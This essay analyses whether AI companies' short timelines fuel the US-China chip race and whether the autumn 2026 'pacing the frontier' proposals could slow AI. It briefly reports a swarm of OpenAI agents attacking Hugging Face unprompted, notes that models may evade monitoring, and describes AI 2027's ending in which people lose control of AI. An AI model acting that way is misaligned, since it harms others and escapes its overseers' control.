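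Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argued that the two sides of the debate over selling AI chips to China disagreed mainly about timing. It said that selling China the chips to build superintelligence would be reckless if superintelligence is close, but that if it isn't, the ban shuts American companies out of their largest potential market and encourages Chinese competitors. The article favoured selling on the grounds that AI progress had levelled off, which the rapid progress of 2026 has since disproved. Its point about timing still explains why people who agreed that there was a race could disagree about selling chips.

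The Biden and Trump administrations both talked about beating China. Senior officials under Biden took imminent AGI seriously and restricted chips, while several of Trump's advisers doubted it and loosened the restrictions. This rough comparison suggests that developers' timelines influence how the United States competes with China more than whether it does. But the difference in chip policy may have other causes. Nvidia lobbied hard against the controls, and Transformer describes close ties between Trump's advisers and investors who opposed regulation.

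In November 2026 US policy moved back towards restriction. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported that month that a new rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been running Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing them. The need to close this gap in the earlier controls is enough to explain the rule, even if no official had become more worried about AGI. By then officials could also see how capable AI systems had become without relying on forecasts.

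The argument from competition has been especially useful against regulation, where it works without a predicted date. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the reasoning that a country should accept as few rules as possible because it must outrun its adversaries. Smaller countries hear a version of it too. At a G20 meeting in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told commerce and technology ministers that being "left behind" would be the worst outcome, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

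### The claim that the race is a fiction

Some researchers think that American talk of a race could create the race it describes. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the story of a race from an actual race and thought both were dangerous. Either might make conflict between countries more likely or encourage people to neglect safety. They thought the story had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had just announced its ambition to lead in AI.

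Ó hÉigeartaigh took a stronger position in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he found no good evidence that China was trying to win a race to AGI. The race that did exist was mostly between American companies. Many of the people who warned about China stood to benefit from the investment and lighter regulation that such warnings encourage.

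The claim that the Chinese government is trying to get AGI before the United States fits Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy better than most claims about AI timelines do, because it was already either true or false in 2025. A forecast that powerful AI would exist by 2027 may not have been either yet. If China wasn't trying to get AGI first, and American preparations persuade it to start, the originally false belief will have become true.

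Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how warnings from American AI companies could speed up a race with China. The heads of these companies tell officials in Washington that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else, and Chinese leaders can hear them too. For a Chinese leader who believed them, the obvious responses would be to catch up as quickly as possible or to stop the United States from becoming dominant, perhaps by disrupting the production of advanced chips. Either response would convince Americans that the warnings had been right, and they would speed up further. In game theorists' models of AI races, too, a belief that the other side will race can be enough to start one.

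*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, argues more broadly that the race story is powerful because it can fulfil itself, whether or not it is accurate. Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, points out that nobody knows where the finish line is. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes her as arguing that a country that thinks it is in a race can therefore never safely slow down or help anyone else. The historian Lawrence Freedman adds that domestic pressures can keep states in a competition as much as any real need to compete.

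Developers' timelines make Harding's problem worse in one way, because they seem to provide the missing finish line. A country can pursue the goal of leading the world in AI indefinitely and at its own pace. The goal of building AGI before China does, probably within three years, has a deadline and a single winner, so a government that sees the race this way has a much stronger reason to cut corners.

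But these writers mostly argue from logic and historical examples, and don't show which officials changed their minds and why. *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 study of how governments imagine AI's future, finds policy documents in several countries that treat AI's path as largely settled in advance. But it says it is unclear whether policymakers get such ideas from lobbyists, the media or somewhere else, and suggests that researchers interview the people involved.

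### Chinese plans and laboratories

Chinese policy documents partly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive national plan for AI. The initiative aims to spread the use of AI across industries, mainly to strengthen the economy and deal with an ageing population. The latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, does commit the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this wording is cautious for a national plan and doesn't specify a method or date.

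The Chinese term for AGI also sounds less dramatic than the English one, because it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses rather than a machine that will outdo people at everything. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries compete over technologies like these, but being first matters less because others can adopt them later and still benefit.

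Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon. These advisers saw current methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which it would probably have to do to compete with the largest American laboratories because China has fewer advanced chips.

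Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. But their companies have spent far less than American ones. Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion, including its public share offering, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, who has won the Turing Award, think AGI will require systems that can interact with the physical world.

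Low spending is an imperfect measure of what these companies want. They have less capital than their American rivals and can't freely buy the best chips, so some might spend much more if they could. A Chinese lab may also focus on efficiency because it is short of money and chips.

The Chinese government could also have plans that it hasn't published. Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't appear, "at any rate in public", to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. A very large project would be difficult to hide completely. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that intelligence agencies could look for one by monitoring data centres' electricity use. It also mentions evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment"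 and American technology shares fell sharply, but later analysis suggested that the model's performance could have been predicted from existing trends.

The agreement among Western researchers that China isn't racing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them have worked together. Transformer's article is based largely on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two of the Rendall paper's three authors had already made a similar argument in *Against racing to AGI*. The strongest evidence is the Chinese documents and the absence of a large state project, both of which others can check.

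### Beijing's response to US controls

China has reacted strongly to US chip policy. After the US controls, it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chip makers need. In May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry, and in 2025 it retaliated with restrictions on rare earths and other critical minerals. In the summer of 2025 the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to answer security concerns about its chips, and the University of Technology Sydney (2025) expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which each side's measures give the other a reason for stronger ones.

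Triolo concludes in The Cairo Review that the idea of an arms race to AGI now appears to be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Most of this evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that losing access to foreign chips gives a country good reason to make its own, whether for AGI, factories or phones. The controls probably made Beijing more determined, but China was investing in chips long before them. The 2024 fund was the third round of state-led investment in a decade, and Made in China 2025 was already nine years old.

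Some evidence suggests that American rhetoric also affects debates inside China. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the United States released its Action Plan. At one meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made it harder for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it suggests that race talk can weaken the position of cautious people in the other country even if it doesn't persuade that country's leaders to pursue AGI.

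The controls have provoked the Chinese government and also slowed Chinese developers. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, in a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, quoted the head of DeepSeek as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on advanced chips were. The Business Times later reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

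The same fear of a Chinese AGI may therefore have had opposite effects on two predictions. The prediction of a technological struggle with China became more accurate as each government retaliated against the other. But the controls left Chinese laboratories with fewer chips, so the prediction that China might soon build AGI first, which was meant as a warning, became less likely to come true. In the long run, the controls could make China more likely to build AGI first if they lead it to develop a chip industry that eventually supplies its laboratories with more compute than they would otherwise have bought.

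The United States and China would probably be competing over AI even if no AI company had published a timeline. Both wanted AI for their economies and armed forces before most officials had heard of AGI, and their wider disputes over trade and technology began for other reasons. Timelines seem to have added urgency and given some American officials a reason to treat chips as the key to a single, decisive contest.

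People who favour racing can accept that China is not yet trying to win the race. Aschenbrenner expected it to start trying once its leaders understood what AGI would mean, and he thought the United States should build up its lead before then. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this would make a Chinese race more likely, because American racing would convince Beijing that holding back was too risky. American restraint in public statements would make little difference if Chinese leaders respond mainly to what AI systems can do, but talk of winning could be very harmful if they respond mainly to American intentions. By March 2026, after more than three years of progress since ChatGPT and many American speeches about the race, their new Five-Year Plan committed them only to exploring ways of developing general AI.

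## Warnings that may slow the progress they predict

A warning of fast AI progress slows that progress only if it reaches people who can delay development, they act on it, and the delay outweighs any speed-up the warning causes by attracting investors or alarming rivals. For example, if a warning persuades governments to hold up training for eight months but also persuades investors to buy chips that bring powerful AI forward by a year, powerful AI arrives four months sooner than it would have without the warning.

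A single actor can speed AI up more easily than it can slow it down. One investor can speed it up by paying for more chips, but one laboratory can delay the most advanced AI only by as much as its lead. If a laboratory three months ahead of its nearest rival stops work for six months, the rival reaches the same level after three, so the next advance comes only three months late. A six-week pause would cause the full six-week delay because it is shorter than the lead.

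Unlike most forecasters, the head of an AI company who predicts trouble can help prevent it by slowing at least their own company's work. The autumn of 2026 is the best test so far of whether such warnings slow progress, because leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown while their companies were among the leading developers.

### Amodei's first essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei called this "pacing" and distinguished it from a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

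Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

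Only that last fear is a forecast. The acceleration and the attack had already happened, so if the essay does slow AI down, those events may be much of the reason.

Amodei hadn't always favoured slowing down. He wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models are much more informative, and he thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

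His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

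Altman replied within about a day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right". Altman later said that the shift towards safety would have downsides but would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

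The essay's warning seems to have reached the right people, but it may not have changed their minds. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's full reply, in which he wrote that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. The company might have moved in this direction without the essay, but the essay probably made it safer for OpenAI to say so. A laboratory that would rather go slowly if its rivals did has to believe that they will, and public agreement is some evidence of that. Evaluators working inside both companies would provide better evidence, because they could see whether either was secretly speeding ahead.

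### Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 22 November. Developers train a language model in two main stages. They first pretrain it to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage. Perplexity expresses the same thing on a different scale.

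In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's perplexity figures and suggested that developers use the measure to set shared safety standards. He proposed that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI's behaviour. He also expected further transformative capabilities once the logarithm of perplexity fell to around 0.68–0.7, but he gave no date and did not know what the capabilities would be.

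If others adopted Pachocki's proposal, a binding limit could make OpenAI miss its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. He acknowledged that publishing the figures also gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, and in some models of AI races, rivals who learn that they are close take more risks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Altman nevertheless called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the field would agree to common limits.

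Loss per token is hard to compare across laboratories because their models split text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2. A model that splits the word into two tokens has a loss of 0.6 per token, while one that splits it into three has a loss of 0.4. A limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic before OpenAI, even if their models were equally capable.

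Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, sets out his examples:

- Loss misses progress from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and would hit a limit first, yet it scores 137 to o3's 149.
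- Companies could game it. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost.
- It could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

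Kaplan would also track what models can do after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These are sensible additions, but each is harder to measure than loss and gives companies more to argue about. By early December, both companies had published data and said they wanted limits, but neither had named a limit it would accept.

### Anthropic's second essay

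Anthropic had meanwhile begun to slow some of its own work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a possible federal law and describes what the company was doing voluntarily. The essay mixes requests, promises and completed actions, and only the promises and completed actions can be credited to Anthropic.

Amodei asks Congress to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60–90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

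Anthropic promises not to use any model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the gap between this period and the 60–90 days as a sign of investor pressure. Amodei describes the shorter period as an experiment that the company may extend.

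Anthropic's largest step so far has been to delay pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. It moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were moving at the end of November. Embedded evaluators had started work, and Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

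These steps differ in how much they slow progress. Pausing a release keeps a model from customers, but researchers inside the company can keep using it. Moving senior staff to security probably slows progress more, since they can't work on capabilities at the same time. Delaying pretraining slows progress most directly, although researchers may use the six weeks to find better training methods and then get a stronger model from the same run.

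The waiting period may also delay research by less than 14 days each time, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model for research during the wait. It would slow research more if each new model were far better at research than the last. Recursive self-improvement would also be most dangerous in that case, so the rule addresses the right problem even if the wait is short.

### Too small or too convenient

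Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, thinks the offer is hopelessly inadequate. After the first essay, he compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. After the second, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. If AI that nobody can stop is six model generations away, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days.

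The same calculation with 60–90 days gives about 12–18 months, roughly the lower half of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could make a large difference. By his own reasoning, the law he proposes might provide enough time to matter, while Anthropic's promise almost certainly wouldn't. He could answer that if one company waited that long, another would take the lead. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. This position is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and the writer Scott Alexander started a debate about it that autumn by arguing against it.

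Karpf objects more to who would be in charge. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. Bank supervisors can work effectively among a bank's employees because the law requires them to be there. Without such a law, Karpf expects AI companies to capture the evaluators who work inside them, as Enron captured its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He also observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

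A proposal can serve a company's interests and still slow AI. If the law made every leading developer wait 60 days, the rule's convenience to Anthropic would hardly affect the arrival date. Karpf's worry about evaluators is more damaging, because the scheme depends on rivals believing their reports. Liam Byrne, a British MP, complained in November that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in one evaluator's report.

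Anthropic's strategy is to lead the field and show by example that responsible practices are possible, but Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and doubts that this is a good trade. The second essay did not alarm investors. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day it appeared, though other news may have moved them.

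### The political response

Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might be approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants to use the presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, and the public must be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

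Burnham said his intervention had come from conversations with Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, from the government's AI Security Institute and from talks with other leaders. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said of people in the laboratories that "even they are becoming worried that things are accelerating". His account is much better evidence of influence than exists for most of the policies in the US-China race, where officials rarely said what had persuaded them.

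The institute's advice also rested partly on information from the companies. In a letter dated 29 November, it warned Burnham that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the letter cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' work in September was worth roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. But Burnham had other reasons to be alarmed. He told the committee that the authorities had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

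A week earlier, Al Jazeera reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. His call is harder to connect to the autumn's essays, because he had been urging governments to act on AI for years. In June 2023 he said that the alarm bells were loudest from the developers, so he had evidently heard their warnings long before Amodei wanted to slow down.

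None of this restrains anyone yet. Burnham's four guardrails don't include a limit on the speed of development, the part of Amodei's plan that would most directly delay powerful AI. The United States has also taken small steps. Amodei's second essay mentions a White House accord that supported embedded evaluators across the industry, and a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline would not slow either country's laboratories, but it might make each government less likely to assume the worst about the other.

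### AI 2027 and the charge that warnings backfire

A warning can also persuade the wrong people. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the hardest case. It describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might build superhuman AI. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Scott Alexander argued against stopping unilaterally. The scenario has a "race" ending, in which people lose control of AI, and a "slowdown" ending that turns out better.

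Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed to predict accurately. They also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a good future, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. So they wanted to influence events, though they left open what people should do.

Readers of AI 2027 could draw opposite conclusions from it. Someone who believes its "race" ending, in which AI takes over, might want every company to slow down. Someone who believes its timeline and distrusts China might want the United States to hurry, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness. Whether a short timeline leads people to speed up or slow down therefore also depends on what they think their rivals will do and whether they think anyone can control the result.

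Anyone who remembered only the title of AI 2027 came away with a more urgent forecast than its authors had made. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because AI could arrive many years after that year but only a few years before it.

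The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of large language models, thinks warnings of this kind have backfired. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who say AGI is imminent gave AI companies free publicity, made the companies rich on promises they had yet to keep, and convinced the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He is criticizing such people in general rather than *AI 2027* in particular.

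Marcus's main example is the clash between Anthropic and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Amodei refused to let the government use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control, and Altman then signed a contract that Marcus considers weak. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because of the hype. He also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that people who warn about AI expect politicians to respond sensibly to careful arguments and don't allow for bad faith, impulsiveness and petty rivalry.

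Mock makes a good point, and the four conditions for self-fulfilment don't require officials to be sensible. But Marcus's main evidence that warnings had influence is that officials wanted the technology. The armed forces could see for themselves that AI was useful, and companies were telling them so without mentioning catastrophe. His essay also assumes that forecasts of AGI within a few years were far too early, an assumption that AI's rapid progress since then has made much harder to defend. The charge could still be true without that assumption, because accurate warnings can attract investors just as exaggerated ones can.

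One defence of the warnings is that silence would not have kept AI's potential secret, since investors could already hear from the heads of the leading companies that AGI was only a few years away. Independent forecasters added an account of how AGI could go wrong, detailed enough for others to dispute.

Two of the scenario's authors have since worked on ways to slow AI down. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call slowing capabilities "extremely necessary and urgent" and support Pachocki's limits, though they think other methods would be better. This rebuts any suggestion that the authors wanted a race, but not Marcus's criticism, since he accepts that the people he criticises meant well.

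### Signs of an actual slowdown

So far the evidence favours acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If Anthropic's loss were falling at the same pace, a six-week delay would forgo about as much improvement as the old trend produced in ten months. The delay is substantial by that standard, but progress would still be much faster than it was in 2025.

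The warnings of autumn 2026 have clearly influenced what company leaders and some politicians say, and they preceded a real delay at one company. There is no sign yet that the field as a whole is moving more slowly than it would have without them. This doesn't mean that they failed, because three months is too short to see much effect on models that take many months to build. The acceleration was well under way by September, so it doesn't show that the warnings sped up progress.

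Lower spending on capabilities at several leading laboratories would be much stronger evidence than another statement of support. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the compute that companies devote to capabilities work. They define this work broadly, and would rather count some harmless projects than let companies avoid the limit by relabelling theirs.

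Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how companies allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic expects its own figures to change if companies coordinate the pace of development. If companies agree to do so and the figures stay the same, the agreement is probably having little effect.

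Evaluators would also need to check that companies weren't saving up progress for later. Larsen and colleagues warn that if only loss were limited, researchers could keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company that later broke the limit, or a rival that stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. Despite the temporary slowdown, powerful AI might arrive almost as soon as it would have without the limit.

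A lasting slowdown would not prove that the warnings had worked, because a shortage of chips or electricity could also slow every laboratory at once. The clearest sign that they had worked would be companies choosing to wait because of the risks their own leaders have described, even though they have enough compute to train a more capable model and customers who would pay for it.

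## Whether accurate predictions show foresight or self-fulfilment

In March 2025, in a public summary of its advice to the White House, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, though the submission itself said only that powerful AI could emerge that soon. By December 2026 powerful AI had not arrived, but the prediction looked much more plausible than it had to most outsiders at the time it was made. If powerful AI does arrive at about the predicted time, Anthropic will seem to have shown foresight, but its prediction and others like it might also have attracted some of the money and talent that helped powerful AI arrive by then.

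### Making the prediction testable

Because it is hard to tell when an AI matches a Nobel Prize winner, the AI safety organization Redwood Research restated the prediction in late 2025 in terms of the work AI could do. Under this version, powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research and development without human help, virtually all the scientific research people can do remotely at most companies, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. Redwood would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. It also worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027 to estimate what Anthropic should expect before then.

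| Date | What the prediction implied |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Research engineers work 1.3 times as fast with AI |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI can do virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists |

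Redwood thought powerful AI by early 2027 was about 6% likely and expected engineers to be only 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026. Its main reason was a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. If the trend continued, AI would succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks by the end of 2026. According to Todd, AI reached that level in April.

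It is less clear whether progress kept up with the table. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as a few years before, but said that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold gain very unlikely. The true figure for June could have been close to the table's "almost 3" or well below it.

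One of Amodei's shorter-term predictions has failed. In early 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood judged that this hadn't happened on time, though it called the situation complicated. In mid-2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, so even Anthropic may not have reached 90% by then.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

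The best evidence on how fast Anthropic is improving its models comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

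METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

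Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers speed up.

The assessment changed the minds of some well-informed forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that it implied AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of this by November below 4%. The group, which includes Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This means a system that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers.

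They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. That level of ability is closer to Anthropic's definition of powerful AI, so even these forecasters probably thought early 2027 was somewhat too soon. Others disagree. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil gives AI more competent than any human expert about a 20% chance of arriving before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

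The 1.7 figure is hard to reconcile with Redwood's earlier estimate that if engineers worked ten times as fast, AI progress as a whole might be only about 70% faster. If both were right, Anthropic's engineers would be working ten times as fast, which is twice the speed-up in Redwood's table for September and more than anyone reports. AI may be helping with more than engineering, such as choosing experiments, or Redwood may have underestimated the effect of faster engineering on overall progress. METR's estimate could also be too high.

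Anthropic's own data on automation suggest a later date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps does nearly all of it by the end of that year. That would be about ten months later than the date in the table. Anthropic's prediction would then have been wrong, but by much less than the expectations of most people who thought it absurd.

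### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Todd compared forecasts by AI company leaders, AI experts, superforecasters, the public and himself with 18 months of results. Many of the forecasts came from a panel that asked for numbers, such as AI's score on a given benchmark by a given date. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but AI reached 94% by September. He also looked at a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, although full validation could take several years.

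Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

That rule implies shorter delays for the leaders' short-term predictions than for their long-term ones. Something due in six months that takes 18 is a year late. If the same ratio applied to Anthropic's two-year prediction, powerful AI could arrive at any time from early 2027 to early 2031. The leaders' predictions are also harder to score than the panel's. Redwood complained that Anthropic had not defined its prediction precisely or said what it expected to see in the meantime.

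The comparison covers only one period, in which AI advanced unusually fast, so anyone who always predicts rapid progress would have done well. Unlike the other groups Todd scored, the leaders also control some of what they are predicting.

### Four explanations for an accurate prediction

If a developer's prediction turns out right, or nearly right, there are at least four possible reasons:

- Inside knowledge: the company had seen unreleased models and experimental results. Outsiders who get to see the same data should then move towards its view.
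- A visible trend: AI was already improving quickly, which led the company to predict further progress and also continued to produce it. Outsiders who extrapolated the trend should then have done about as well as the company, and the trend should have begun before the prediction.
- Self-fulfilment: people believed the prediction and acted on it. More money, chips or talent should then have gone into AI than would have otherwise, and the gains should have come from those resources.
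- A loosened definition: the company, or its audience, settled for less than it had originally predicted. The prediction should then fail if someone applies the original definition.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A company could read the trend correctly, know a little more than outsiders, attract some investment by publishing its forecast, and then judge the forecast's accuracy generously.

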